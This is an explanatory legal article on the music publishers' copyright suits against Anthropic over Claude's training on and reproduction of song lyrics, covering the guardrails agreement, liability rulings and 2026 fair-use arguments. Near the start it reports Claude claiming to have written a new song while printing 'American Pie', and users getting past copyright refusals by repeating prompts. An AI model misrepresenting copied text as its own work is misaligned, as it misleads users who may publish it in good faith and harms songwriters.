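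### The lyrics Claude returned in 2023

The publishers' *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023) shows ten of Claude's answers beside the actual lyrics. Some of the prompts simply asked for a song. When asked for the words of Katy Perry's "Roar", Claude returned nearly all of them, leaving out some backing shouts and the repeated choruses at the end.

Other prompts did not name a song. When asked for a song about the death of Buddy Holly, the rock and roll singer killed in a 1959 plane crash, Claude said it had written one and then gave almost all of Don McLean's "American Pie", leaving out the first verse. A request for a poem in the style of the band Lynyrd Skynyrd produced most of "Sweet Home Alabama". When asked for a short piece of fiction in the style of Louis Armstrong, Claude set out "What a Wonderful World" as prose and added a few new verses.

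The publishers argued that Claude could return these lyrics only because Anthropic had trained it on them. Memorised training text is by far the most likely source, since Claude could not search the web in 2023 and the prompts did not contain the lyrics. The answers do not show which dataset the lyrics came from or how many copies Anthropic made, and they came from models that Anthropic has long since replaced. The publishers alleged similar output for every song on their list.

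Anthropic can less easily blame its users when Claude reproduces existing lyrics in response to a general request. A user who asks for the words to a famous song by title presumably knows that somebody owns it, but one who asks for a new song about Buddy Holly may not recognise "American Pie" and could record or publish it in good faith.

Shubha Ghosh, a law professor at Syracuse University, thought the case differed in an important way from authors' earlier suits against AI companies because websites already licensed lyrics, according to IPWatchdog's *Latest Copyright Suit against Generative AI Targets Anthropic's 'Claude'*.

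Claude sometimes refused to give lyrics, citing copyright. The publishers said that entering the same prompt again often produced the lyrics. They argued that the refusals proved Anthropic knew about the problem and could control it.

The publishers claimed that Anthropic had directly infringed their copyrights, was both contributorily and vicariously liable for its users' infringement, and had removed copyright management information.

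### The move to California and the guardrails agreement

In November 2023 the publishers asked the Nashville court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would restrain Anthropic until the case was over. Anthropic replied that a court in Tennessee had no jurisdiction over it. The publishers pointed to Claude's customers and users in the state, but on 24 June 2024 the court agreed with Anthropic and, without ruling on the injunction, sent the case to the Northern District of California, where it became case 5:24-cv-03811. Judge Eumi K. Lee took over the case in August 2024 and heard argument on a renewed request for the injunction that November.

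The publishers wanted two things from the injunction. Anthropic was to keep the guardrails it had by then put in place, and it was to stop using their lyrics to train new models. The two sides settled the guardrails part themselves, and Lee approved their agreement on 2 January 2025. Under Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation* (2025), Anthropic must do the following:

- Keep its existing guardrails on its current models and products.
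- Apply guardrails to text input and output in new models and products, in a manner consistent with the existing ones. It may change how they work, provided that the changes do not materially reduce their effectiveness.
- Investigate if the publishers notify it in writing that the guardrails are failing to stop Claude from reproducing their lyrics, in whole or in part, or from creating derivative works based on their songs. The publishers can do this at any time while the case lasts, and for any song they own or control, not only the 500.
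- Send a detailed written answer explaining when and how it will fix the problem, or state clearly that it will not.

If Anthropic refuses to fix a problem, the publishers can ask Lee to step in quickly, and she can enforce the agreement like any other court order.

Anthropic did not promise that Claude would never print a lyric. The agreement does not describe the guardrails or set a test for how well they must work, so a dispute over whether a change had weakened them could be hard to resolve. Anthropic admitted no wrongdoing, and both sides kept their positions on training. Only the parties can rely on the agreement, so the Elvis owners and the other publishers who sued later cannot use its complaints procedure.

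### Why Lee refused to stop the training

The remaining request was to keep the publishers' lyrics out of future training. A preliminary injunction, like a permanent one, requires irreparable harm that money could not compensate for. Anthropic argued that the publishers had shown no such harm and that training was fair use anyway, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools*. Lee refused the injunction on 25 March 2025. The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) quotes her reasons at length in *AI copyright litigation recent legal developments*.

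One problem with the order the publishers wanted was its scope, which Lee called "enormous and seemingly ever-expanding". It would have covered their present and future catalogues as well as the songs on their list. She doubted that she could enforce it, and it might have included songs the publishers did not own.

The larger problem was the lack of evidence that training itself caused harm. The publishers said that Claude damaged their reputation and their songwriters' by giving out lyrics without credit or mixing them with other text. Lee pointed out that this harm came from Claude's output, which the January agreement already dealt with. In settling that part of the motion, the publishers had given up much of their support for the rest. Their witnesses called unlicensed use damaging in general terms but did not explain how training alone had hurt anyone. Lee reasoned that every infringement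 takes some control away from the owner, so if loss of control were enough, every copyright plaintiff would be entitled to an injunction.

Lee was also unpersuaded by the evidence about licensing. The publishers could not identify a deal they had lost or renegotiated on worse terms because of Claude's training, and she found that lyrics sites offered a different service and did not compete with Claude. The publishers also expected Anthropic's free use to lower prices in the new market for AI training licences. Lee wanted specifics about negotiations with other AI developers, but they had none. Even with that evidence, the loss might not have been irreparable. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG's AI training injunction request shot down by judge in Anthropic lawsuit* reported that she wrote that damages could compensate the publishers if other developers were paying for training licences.

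In their argument about training licences, the publishers also assumed that developers need them, which depends on whether training is fair use. Lee called that an open question and did not decide whether training on lyrics was fair use. She declined to protect a licensing right that no court had yet established.

The ruling therefore rested on the evidence the publishers had early in the case, and they could gather more in discovery. But the judge's reasoning is a problem for any song owner who wants a court to halt training, since a regular trade in licences suggests that money would be an adequate remedy.

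### The late attempt to add torrenting

On 11 August 2025 the publishers asked Lee for permission to add torrenting claims to their complaint, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). They said they had learned of Anthropic's torrenting from Alsup's rulings that summer in the authors' case, and they alleged that the pirated books included collections of lyrics and sheet music. They wanted to sue over the downloads and alleged uploads. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers Want to Add Download Claim to Anthropic AI Suit* (2025) reported their estimate that LibGen held more than a thousand illegal copies of sheet music.

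The deadline for amending the complaint had passed in December 2024. After such a deadline, a federal judge may allow a change only for good cause, which depends mainly on whether the party asking has been diligent. The publishers said they had only just found out. Anthropic replied in its *Defendant's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Extend Case Deadlines* (2025) that the publishers could have known a year earlier, because the authors had described the pirated book collections and their circulation over BitTorrent when suing Anthropic in August 2024.

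The publishers' conduct that month made their position worse. They had persuaded the court not to link their case to the authors' case by arguing that theirs involved "different sources of data", such as Common Crawl, YouTube and licensed lyrics services. They then amended their complaint in April 2025 without mentioning torrenting.

Anthropic also complained about the extra work. It said a dispute over the lyrics of 499 songs would become one over potentially millions of books, and would require new evidence on the market for songbooks and new experts on file-sharing. The publishers had already demanded that it search the files of nine more people, including its chief executive and president.

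Lee denied the request at a hearing on 8 October 2025. She found that the publishers had not been diligent, as Miller (2025) reported in *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers*. She gave her reasons orally, and the brief written order does not repeat them.

The judge objected to the delay and did not rule on whether the torrenting was lawful. The publishers were free to bring the same allegations in a separate suit, which they did on 28 January 2026. The split still helped Anthropic, because in the first Concord case it can defend its training on lyrics without also having to defend the pirated library.

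### Liability for what Claude's users do

Two days before that hearing, Lee had ruled that the publishers could pursue Anthropic for its users' infringement. If a user gets the lyrics of "Roar" from Claude and posts them on a website, the user may have infringed Concord's copyright, and the copyright owner can sometimes recover from a company that helped or profited from the infringement.

In California's federal courts at that time, contributory infringement required a company to know about someone else's infringement and either materially contribute to it or induce it. An online service could be liable if it knew of specific infringing material and failed to take simple steps against it. Vicarious infringement applies to a company that could have supervised the infringer and had a direct financial interest in the infringement, even if the company didn't know about it.

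Lee had dismissed both claims with leave to amend on 26 March 2025, the day after she refused the injunction. The publishers had quoted Claude's answers but had not identified any outside user who obtained infringing lyrics, or shown that Anthropic knew of one, according to *Anthropic scores dismissal of secondary liability, DMCA CMI claims of Concord Music* (2025), from ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a site that tracks AI lawsuits. Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the direct infringement claim, which went ahead.

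In their amended complaint, the publishers used the guardrails themselves as evidence of what Anthropic knew. They alleged that Anthropic:

- built the guardrails after it detected specific cases of infringement;
- collected users' prompts and Claude's answers, including copied lyrics, in order to improve them;
- received a notice each time a request for the publishers' lyrics set one off;
- studied how users got around them and when they failed.

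Anthropic denied these allegations, but Lee had to assume at that stage that they were true. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025) held that they were enough to infer actual knowledge. On the vicarious claim, Anthropic disputed only the financial interest. The publishers answered that business customers pay for Claude by the amount of text, so Anthropic earns money when a user requests a lyric and again when Claude supplies it. Lee accepted this and let both claims proceed. She also revived the claim about copyright management information.

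Under her reasoning on knowledge, a more careful company would be easier to sue, because a developer that monitors its model for copied lyrics learns about infringement that a careless developer would never notice. The Supreme Court largely removed this problem the following spring by changing the test.

### Did *Cox* end the user-infringement claims?

In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*, record companies won a billion-dollar verdict in 2019 against an internet provider that had failed to deal with customers who pirated music. The Supreme Court overturned the result on 25 March 2026. A company is now liable for contributory infringement only if it induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it, as Rzonca, Jacobs and Simler (2026) explain in *In Vacating $1 Billion Judgment, the Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The publishers' allegations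 about the guardrails were aimed at proving that Anthropic knew about infringement and failed to stop it, which is no longer enough.

On 20 April, less than four weeks later, the publishers dropped both the contributory and the vicarious claims with prejudice, so they cannot bring them again. Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Notice of Voluntary Dismissal of Counts II and III With Prejudice* (2026) gives no reason and does not mention *Cox*. Complete Music Update's *Fallout from Cox mega-damages reversal continues as publishers streamline Anthropic claims* (2026) called the decision the likely cause. The notice came a day before Anthropic's motion for summary judgment was due. Anthropic still included its argument that *Cox* was "fatal" to the contributory claim because it had not encouraged users to infringe and Claude has many lawful uses.

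*Cox* almost certainly explains why the publishers dropped the contributory claim. It explains less well why they dropped the vicarious claim, which the Supreme Court did not address. An appeals court had rejected a vicarious claim against Cox in 2024, partly because the provider charged the same monthly fee whether or not a customer pirated anything. Anthropic charges business customers more as the amount of text increases, so the publishers had a better argument that it profited from infringement. They may have dropped the claim to simplify the case before summary judgment. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted on 24 April that they were still pressing a nearly identical vicarious claim in their second suit.

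Anthropic would not agree to the withdrawal at first, so Lee set a timetable for the two sides to agree on terms or argue the issue. In May, during a 90-day stay of the case, the publishers filed a new complaint without the two claims, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music v. Anthropic I Second Amended Complaint* (2026).

The withdrawal carries a risk for the publishers' case on outputs, because they now have to prove that Anthropic itself makes the copy when Claude prints a lyric. Anthropic could argue that the user makes it by typing the request, just as the customer, not the shop, makes the copies on a self-service photocopier. If Lee agreed, the publishers would have no claim left in this case over those answers. The argument is stronger when a user asks for the words of "Roar" than when a user asks for a new song about Buddy Holly and gets lyrics from "American Pie"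 without choosing that song.

The claims of direct infringement and of removing copyright management information remained. Concord Music Group's *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) had been pending before Lee since 23 March, and Anthropic filed its motion on fair use in April.

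## The 2026 argument over whether training on lyrics is fair use

By early November 2026, Judge Lee had not ruled on whether training Claude on song lyrics was fair use. She heard argument on the question in the first Concord case on 21 October and returned to it on 30 October. Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now* reported a 4 November dismissal in the publishers' second suit, but that dismissal did not decide the fair-use motions.

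Both sides have asked Lee for summary judgment. Concord Music Group and the other publishers filed first, on 23 March. They want her to hold that Anthropic copied all 499 songs, both in training Claude and in Claude's answers, and that fair use excuses neither. Anthropic responded on 20 April with its own motion, asking her to hold that the training was fair use and that it is not liable for lyrics in Claude's answers. It also wants to end the claim about copyright management information. MLex's *Anthropic argues using music lyrics to train AI is fair use* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the publishers "have not identified a single work in suit" from which it removed such information. The publishers replied on 17 August and Anthropic on 8 September.

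In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that fair use is ultimately a legal question for the judge, but that a jury may first have to settle the underlying facts, such as how much the copying harmed the market. Lee could therefore decide the whole question herself or hold a trial on some of the facts.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World lists the many outside groups that have offered briefs supporting either the publishers or Anthropic. The publishers' supporters are trade bodies for music publishers, record labels, songwriters, book publishers and news organisations. Anthropic's are a group of copyright professors, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and several technology trade associations. According to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026), Lee's decision will probably influence dozens of other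 suits against AI companies.

### The purpose of the copying

Under the first fair-use factor, Lee has to consider why Anthropic copied the lyrics. Anthropic says it copied them to teach Claude language. In its April brief, Anthropic compared training to the way a person reads books, poems and lyrics and absorbs their themes and style, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music has shot itself in the foot over AI fair use* (2026). Anthropic said the resulting model can reason, explain and write code, abilities that go far beyond the texts it learned from.

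The publishers answer that this describes AI training in general, while fair use depends on how their lyrics in particular were used. They rely on *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* (2023), a Supreme Court case about a portrait of the musician Prince that Andy Warhol based on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith. Warhol's foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine for an issue about Prince. The portrait looked quite different from the photograph, but the Court held that the two served substantially the same purpose, since Goldsmith also licensed her photographs of Prince to magazines. It added that judges must weigh any difference in purpose against the commercial nature of the use.

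The publishers say that they license lyrics for people to read, and that Anthropic's internal records prove it trained Claude partly to supply the same lyrics on request. If they are right, the copying served partly the same purpose as a lyrics site. Anthropic denies that it trained Claude to reproduce lyrics. In its September brief, it argued that this purpose would make little sense because lyrics are already free online and Claude has guardrails against printing them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026).

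The publishers also deny that lyrics contributed to Claude's other abilities. In their August brief, quoted in MLex's *Music publishers say Claude AI does not 'transform' copied lyrics* (2026), they wrote that "AI technology is not alchemy" and mocked the idea that Anthropic copied "American Pie" to help Claude write computer code or carry out drug research.

A model's abilities come from the combined effect of a vast number of texts, so nobody can trace a line of Claude's code back to "American Pie" or to almost any other single document in the training data, including most of the pages about programming. If Anthropic had to prove what each text contributed, training could hardly ever be fair use. Alsup did not require such proof for the authors' books. The publishers' argument is stronger when applied to lyrics as a group, since Anthropic could in principle train a model without them and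 measure the difference. Anthropic has the burden of proving fair use, so a lack of evidence on this point could hurt it more than the publishers.

### Whether Anthropic needed the lyrics

According to PayAuthors' summary of the September brief, Anthropic says it did not seek out lyrics but collected them as a byproduct, because building a general-purpose model required essentially all the text publicly available on the internet. Lyrics made up a tiny fraction of the hundreds of billions of words it gathered. For example, a million lyrics of 300 words each would make up 0.1% of a 300-billion-word collection.

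The publishers argued in August that if Anthropic had no particular need for their lyrics, it had no justification for copying them, according to PayAuthors' *Publishers answer that Anthropic's own claim it does not need their lyrics* (2026). In March they had suggested that Anthropic could stop training on lyrics if the lyrics mattered so little to its business.

Anthropic would find it awkward to say either that Claude needed lyrics in particular or that it did not. If Claude needed them, the obvious reason is to help it quote or write lyrics. If it did not, Anthropic has to explain why it should have them for free. Anthropic can argue that it needed the whole body of public text, even though it could have done without any one part. Alsup accepted similar reasoning about books.

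*Warhol* does not fully support the publishers' argument either. The Supreme Court said that copying can be justified in two senses. In the broad sense, a use is justified if it has a distinct purpose that serves the aims of copyright without replacing the original. In the narrower sense, it is justified if the copying is reasonably necessary for the new purpose. For example, the rap group 2 Live Crew could not have parodied Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" without using some of it. The Court said the narrower justification is particularly relevant when the new use shares the original's purpose or may substitute for it. Whether Anthropic needed the lyrics therefore matters most if Lee first agrees with the publishers about why it copied them.

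To leave lyrics out, Anthropic could easily have blocked the main lyrics sites by web address, but finding every verse that fans have pasted into forums would have been much harder. Lee might therefore find it reasonable to collect stray lyrics as part of the web but see less reason to copy entire lyrics sites.

### One use or two?

In its September reply, Anthropic argued that the publishers had wrongly treated training and outputs as a single use. *Warhol* supports judging them separately, because the Supreme Court considered only the foundation's licence to the magazine and said nothing about whether Warhol had been entitled to make the portrait. On this approach, Lee could hold that Anthropic trained Claude lawfully even if some of Claude's answers infringed.

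The publishers cite the same case for the rule that a judge must look at the specific use of the specific work. They say the outputs show why Anthropic copied the lyrics. Lee can treat the outputs as evidence of purpose without treating the copying and the outputs as one act, just as a shop's sales records can show why it bought its stock.

In the authors' case, Anthropic tried and failed to persuade Alsup to treat all its copies as a single use. In the lyrics case it now separates them, which helps it because a clear division would keep the lyrics Claude printed in 2023 from undermining its defence of training.

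The publishers also stress that Anthropic is a business, which they said in March was worth $380 billion. They complain that Alsup did not consider this when he judged the purpose of training, and that Judge Chhabria mentioned that Meta's use was commercial but gave it no weight. They prefer *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* (2025), in which a federal judge in Delaware rejected a fair-use defence. Ross had copied summaries of legal points from Thomson Reuters' research service, Westlaw, to train a competing research tool. Ross and Westlaw were selling the same kind of service to the same lawyers, so their purposes were more alike than those of lyrics and Claude. The comparison works better when Claude is used to supply or write lyrics.

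### Creative works, copied whole

The second factor favours the publishers, as it favoured the authors in both 2025 rulings. The publishers cite *Leadsinger v. BMG Music Publishing* (2008), in which the federal appeals court for California held that song lyrics are at the core of what copyright protects. The court rejected a fair use claim by Leadsinger, which sold karaoke machines that showed lyrics on a screen. The decision binds Lee and is particularly relevant to answers in which Claude prints the words of a song.

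On the third factor, the publishers say that Anthropic used all or nearly all of each lyric. Courts compare the amount taken with the size of the original work, so Anthropic's point that lyrics were a tiny part of its data does not help it. Judge Learned Hand wrote in a 1936 case about a film based on a play that a plagiarist cannot excuse himself by showing how much of his own work he did not take. Anthropic's better argument is that a language model learns from complete texts and that very little of the copied material reaches the public. Alsup relied on both points, but nobody in his case alleged that Claude had revealed the authors' text.

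Anthropic therefore needs Lee to accept that its guardrails work. In September it cited expert analysis that the current ones are "extremely effective". The publishers say it added copyright guardrails only after they sued, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026). Anthropic says it had long used guardrails and later strengthened them. Some of the answers the publishers collected in 2023 were refusals, so Claude had some safeguard by then, though not a reliable one. An expert's finding about the current guardrails is weak evidence of how much of the publishers' lyrics reached users three years earlier.

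### Lyrics sites and licensed adaptations

Much of the publishers' March brief is about the fourth factor, market harm. The publishers argue that Anthropic has damaged or could damage three markets: one for displaying and adapting existing lyrics, one for songs in general, and one for AI training licences.

The first is the best established. The publishers license lyrics to Genius, Spotify, Apple Music, Facebook and YouTube, and to LyricFind and Musixmatch, which pass them on to other services, including Google. People use these services to look up the words of a song, identify a song from a line they remember or find a translation. The publishers say Claude has answered all three kinds of request with their lyrics and without a licence. They make a similar point about adaptations, since they charge for the use of lyrics in remixes, sheet music, karaoke products and greeting cards.

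Anthropic replies with expert analysis that Claude has not reduced interest in online lyrics. This fits Lee's March 2025 decision refusing the injunction, in which she found that lyrics sites offered a different service from Claude. The publishers answer that they do not have to prove an actual loss because, under decisions that bind Lee, it is enough that the market would suffer if the conduct became widespread. If every chatbot could print complete lyrics without paying, Google would have less reason to keep paying for them.

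That argument is strong against a chatbot that prints lyrics freely but weaker against training. A developer could train on every lyric and block nearly all attempts to retrieve them, and the lyrics sites would lose little. Lee's view of the harm to this market may therefore depend on whether she treats training and outputs as one use and how well she thinks the guardrails work.

### AI-written songs and the royalty pool

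The publishers also adopt Chhabria's theory of market dilution. They cite the U.S. Copyright Office's 2025 warning that the speed and scale of AI output pose a serious risk of dilution.

Music has an unusually direct mechanism for this. Streaming services such as Spotify pay rights holders from a pool of money according to their share of all plays. Suppose a service has $1 million for publishers in a month with 100 million plays. A publisher with 10 million of those plays receives $100,000. If listeners also play AI-written songs 5 million times and the pool stays the same size, the publisher receives about $95,200, even though people played its songs equally often.

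Anthropic objects to both the theory and the evidence for it. According to Complete Music Update, it argues that fair use is about substitution, not competition. In its view, a new lyric by Claude does not replace any of the 499 songs, so any harm is ordinary competition from a new entrant. Alsup held much the same view, while Chhabria held the opposite. Lee is free to follow either.

As evidence, Anthropic quotes Universal, which told investors in March 2026, the month the publishers filed their motion, that it saw "no indication that AI royalty dilution is a material issue" for its revenue. In its September brief, Anthropic added that Universal had publicly said generative AI was not causing competitive harm to music publishing.

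These statements are embarrassing for Universal and make it hard for the company to claim large losses so far. They do not settle the fourth factor, because a real loss can be too small to matter to investors in a very large company, and the factor also covers harm to potential markets. Universal also did not speak for Concord or ABKCO. The publishers argue that the harm will grow as models improve, but they have to rely on predictions to show this.

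Their other evidence is mixed. According to The News International, they say that AI-generated songs are flooding streaming platforms and have topped Billboard charts. They also quote from interviews that Anthropic used Claude to conduct with creative professionals, some of whom worried that endless AI music would saturate streaming services, but the interviews do not measure lost income. Whoever made the charting songs may have used specialised music generators, and the lyrics may have come from a person or another company's model.

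At the October hearing, the publishers' lawyer, Matt Oppenheim, said that Claude had received nearly 120,000 requests for synthetic lyrics over six months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). That is about 660 a day. Many of these could have been for birthday verses or jokes that nobody would have paid a songwriter to write. Dilution depends on how many of the lyrics ended up in songs that competed for listeners or replaced work that a lyricist would otherwise have sold.

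Lee asked the publishers how Claude's ability to write lyrics supported their claim that demand for their songs was under threat. Sonal Mehta, for Anthropic, argued that the publishers had identified no specific market harm from Claude or any other large language model. Even if they can identify such harm, they may have to show that training on lyrics made it worse, as Chhabria would have required the authors to do. Claude might write passable verses even if it had been trained only on public-domain poetry and licensed text.

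### Licences for AI training

The last market is for training licences. The publishers say that copyright owners have already signed hundreds of agreements with AI developers. The publishers have themselves licensed songs for training to several companies, including Udio and Klay Vision, which develop AI systems that make music. The Association of American Publishers and the Authors Guild support them in a brief arguing that unlicensed training interferes with such deals, as Publishers Weekly (2026) reported.

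Anthropic replies that the publishers cannot claim a market for training licences, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Both 2025 rulings support this position. Alsup and Chhabria each refused to count lost training fees, Chhabria because he found the argument for counting them circular.

The publishers' best precedent is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), from the federal appeals court in New York. Texaco's scientists photocopied journal articles for their files. The court held that this was not fair use, partly because a clearing house already sold licences for photocopying. Counting lost licence fees as harm can be circular, because a fee is owed only if the use is not fair. The court tried to avoid this by counting only fees from markets that were traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. The publishers can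 argue that training licences now meet that test, as photocopying licences did in 1994.

The publishers have better evidence of a licensing market than they did in March 2025, when Lee criticised them for having no specifics about negotiations with other AI developers, because they can now name deals. However, a licence to train a music generator, which produces finished songs, is weak evidence of what a developer would pay to include lyrics in a general text model. Some developers may also pay to avoid or end a lawsuit rather than because they accept that they need permission. Universal's October 2025 agreement with Udio, for instance, also settled Universal's suit against the company.

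### Who makes the copy when Claude prints a lyric

Even if Anthropic wins on training, it still has to defend the lyrics in Claude's answers. The publishers see little room for a fair use defence there. They quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who testified that AI models should not output copyrighted content because "it's against the law to do so". Anthropic's main defence is that the user who writes the prompt makes the copy. Anthropic (2024) made a version of this argument in Nashville when it opposed the publishers' first request for an injunction.

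Federal courts in California hold a defendant directly liable for infringement only if it engaged in "volitional conduct", meaning that it directly caused the copying. Supplying equipment that someone else uses to copy is not enough. In *Fox Broadcasting v. Dish Network* (2013), the appeals court held that the customer, not Dish, made the copies when recording television programmes with Dish's video recorder. In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the property website Zillow was not directly liable for most of the photographs that others supplied and its system automatically stored and displayed. It was liable for several thousand that its staff had selected and tagged for a searchable collection of home designs.

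Claude does not fit exactly into either category. A user asks for a particular song, much as a Dish customer chose a programme, but the lyric comes from a model that Anthropic trained on text it collected, not from the user. The publishers compare Anthropic to Zillow's staff because it chose the training data and built the system that produces the answers. They also argue that the guardrails prove Anthropic controls what Claude prints.

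Anthropic's description of lyrics as a byproduct helps it here, since it can say that it never selected any of the 499 songs. This argument is weaker when the user did not select the song either, as when a request about Buddy Holly produced "American Pie". The publishers argue that Anthropic's theory would make such users liable for copies they never requested and could not have prevented. Lee could avoid this result by treating the user as the copier only when the user asked for the song.

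### Prompts written by the publishers' own agents

Many of the answers that the publishers rely on came from prompts by their own investigators. The publishers say that Claude produced exact or nearly exact copies of all 499 lyrics when the investigators asked for them directly, and that it also reproduced lyrics in response to dozens of less direct prompts. Robert Leonard, a linguistics professor whom the publishers hired as an expert, compared the answers with the songs and found that they were substantially the same.

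The legal effect of these tests depends on who made the copies. If the person who writes the prompt makes the copy, the investigators made these copies on behalf of the copyright owners, and none of the 499 tests would show infringement, because owners cannot infringe their own copyrights. The publishers argue that if Anthropic made the copies, it does not matter who asked for them. They cite cases in which courts accepted evidence gathered by the owners' agents, including one in which the agents had performed the songs themselves at the defendants' karaoke businesses. Anthropic could argue that someone who requests a copy on the owner's behalf has given permission for it. But the publishers never offered Anthropic a licence, and if a test purchase always counted as consent, owners would struggle to catch infringers.

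The tests are useful to the publishers even if Lee decides that they were not infringements. They show that Claude's models had memorised the lyrics and could print them, which bears on the purpose of training and on market harm. This evidence is stronger if a lyric appeared on the first request than if it took fifty attempts, because a quick result suggests that ordinary users could easily get the lyric too. In December 2025, Anthropic asked the court to order the publishers to hand over the prompts and answers from their testing. The publishers objected that this was a third attempt to get material that their lawyers were entitled to keep confidential, according to Law360's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*.

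Records of real users' conversations avoid this problem. The *Joint Discovery Statement Regarding the Court's October 12, 2025 Order* (2025) describes two sets of these records that Anthropic produced. One is a random sample of 5 million prompts and answers. The other contains about 15,000 pairs that Anthropic found by searching for certain keywords near the titles or lyrics of the songs in the case.

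The random sample of 5 million answers is the better guide to how often Claude prints lyrics. If 50 of them contained a protected lyric, for example, the rate would be about one in 100,000. The set of 15,000 is more likely to contain actual examples, but it cannot give a rate because Anthropic selected it by keyword. Not every pair will be an infringement, since some users may have pasted in a lyric and asked what it meant, and Claude may have refused other requests. The publishers also asked for the names of users who had obtained lyrics, but a judge turned them down in August 2025, so they cannot easily find out what users did with Claude's answers.

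In the spring of 2025, during the argument over how large the sample should be, Anthropic filed an expert statement citing a study that did not exist under the title and authors given. Its lawyer explained that she had used Claude to help prepare the document and called the error an honest citation mistake. The magistrate judge, who handles disputes over evidence in the case, struck part of the statement, Law360 reported.

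The output claim is worth the most to the publishers if they lose on training. Statutory damages allow only one award per song, so the publishers could collect at most about $74.9 million whether they win one claim or both. If training is fair use, they can collect only for songs that Claude unlawfully reproduced. That could be all 499 if Lee counts the investigators' tests. If she counts only copies that outside users received, the publishers will have to find an example for each song in Anthropic's records.

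### The October hearings

The hearing on 21 October lasted all day. Lee seemed open to Anthropic's defence of training, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. She said "mash-up" lyrics produced by AI might be fair use, and she asked how to "slice and dice" the scope of the case.

The answers that the publishers complain about raise different legal issues:

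| What Claude produces | Example | Main issue |
|---|---|---|
| Lyrics that the user asked for | The words of "Roar" | Whether Anthropic or the user made the copy |
| Lyrics that the user did not ask for | "American Pie" in place of a new song about Buddy Holly | Whether the user can be the copier without having chosen the song |
| Altered or combined lyrics | "What a Wonderful World" as prose, with added verses | Whether the result is close enough to infringe and, if so, whether it is fair use |
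| New lyrics | A jingle for an advertiser | Whether the competition counts as market harm |

Lee's remark about mash-ups favours Anthropic, but an earlier appeals ruling supports the publishers. In *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), the defendants combined the children's book *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* with characters and settings from *Star Trek*. The appeals court for California held that this was not fair use because the new book borrowed the original's appeal without commenting on it or making fun of it. The publishers cite the case against what they call Claude's "mashups and mangled copies" of their songs.

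Under that decision, calling a rewritten lyric a "mash-up" does not protect it. If a user asks Claude to rewrite "Roar" to mock the song's own message, the result could be a parody with a good claim to fair use. A rewrite that changes the same words to advertise a gym looks more like the *Star Trek* book. Lee could also find that some mash-ups take too little from any one song to infringe, in which case Anthropic would not need a fair-use defence for them. Her decision on mash-ups will interest the owners of the Elvis songs, who complain about rewrites that keep a song's structure and hooks.

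Lee's tone was different nine days later, on 30 October. The court had set that day aside for the remaining disputes over expert witnesses, but she returned to fair use. She called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and said she had an "overarching concern" about not getting clear answers on the categories of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

Anthropic wants Lee to judge training separately from Claude's answers, yet it defends training by pointing to useful answers, such as code and scientific work, and to the guardrails that block harmful ones. It can reconcile these points by saying that a model's general abilities show why Anthropic built it, while a few copied lyrics are failures that it tried to prevent. But then Lee needs to know how many failures there were, what kind they were and whether users asked for them. The publishers have a similar difficulty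 because they describe copied, altered and entirely new lyrics as parts of a single harmful use, although new lyrics that copy nothing protected do not infringe.

If Lee gets clear categories, she can rule on each separately. She could hold that training was fair use, rule for the publishers on lyrics Claude supplied that users had not requested, and leave a jury to decide what harm the rest did.

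## The January 2026 piracy suit over 20,000 songs

On 28 January 2026, Concord, Universal and ABKCO sued Anthropic again, along with two of its founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and Ben Mann. The second Concord case, number 5:26-cv-00880, is also before Judge Lee. Bloomberg Law's *Music Publishers File Fresh Anthropic AI Suit With Piracy Claim* (2026) noted that the new suit includes the piracy claim she had not let the publishers add to their first.

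The first case concerns Anthropic training Claude on lyrics and Claude sometimes printing them. The main new accusation in the January 2026 suit is that Anthropic torrented hundreds of songbooks from pirate libraries. The publishers allege that this was infringement whatever Anthropic did with the files afterwards. If Lee agrees, Anthropic cannot defend the downloads by showing that training is transformative.

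The publishers also brought claims that continue the first case. They say Anthropic copied their songs again to train each Claude model it has released since they last updated their allegations in that case.

### The two lists and the $3 billion figure

Universal Music Publishing and the other plaintiffs attached two lists of songs to their complaint. Exhibit A has 714 songs that they say were in the torrented books, including "Wild Horses", "Sweet Caroline" and "Viva La Vida". Exhibit B has 20,517 songs that they connect with the training and output of the newer models. They describe both lists as examples, so they may try to add more.

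Press accounts often merge the two. PPC Land put the $3 billion in a headline about pirated songs, and Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026) described the publishers as seeking that sum over torrenting. The publishers did not state a total in the complaint. They asked for up to $150,000 per song, and the figure comes from applying that maximum to the longer list:

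20,517 × $150,000 = $3,077,550,000

The same calculation for the 714 torrented songs gives $107.1 million, about 3.5% of the headline figure.

| Award per song | 714 songs (torrenting) | 20,517 songs (training and output) |
|---|---|---|
| $750, the ordinary minimum | $535,500 | $15.4 million |
| $30,000, the ordinary maximum | $21.4 million | $615.5 million |
| $150,000, the maximum if willful | $107.1 million | $3.08 billion |

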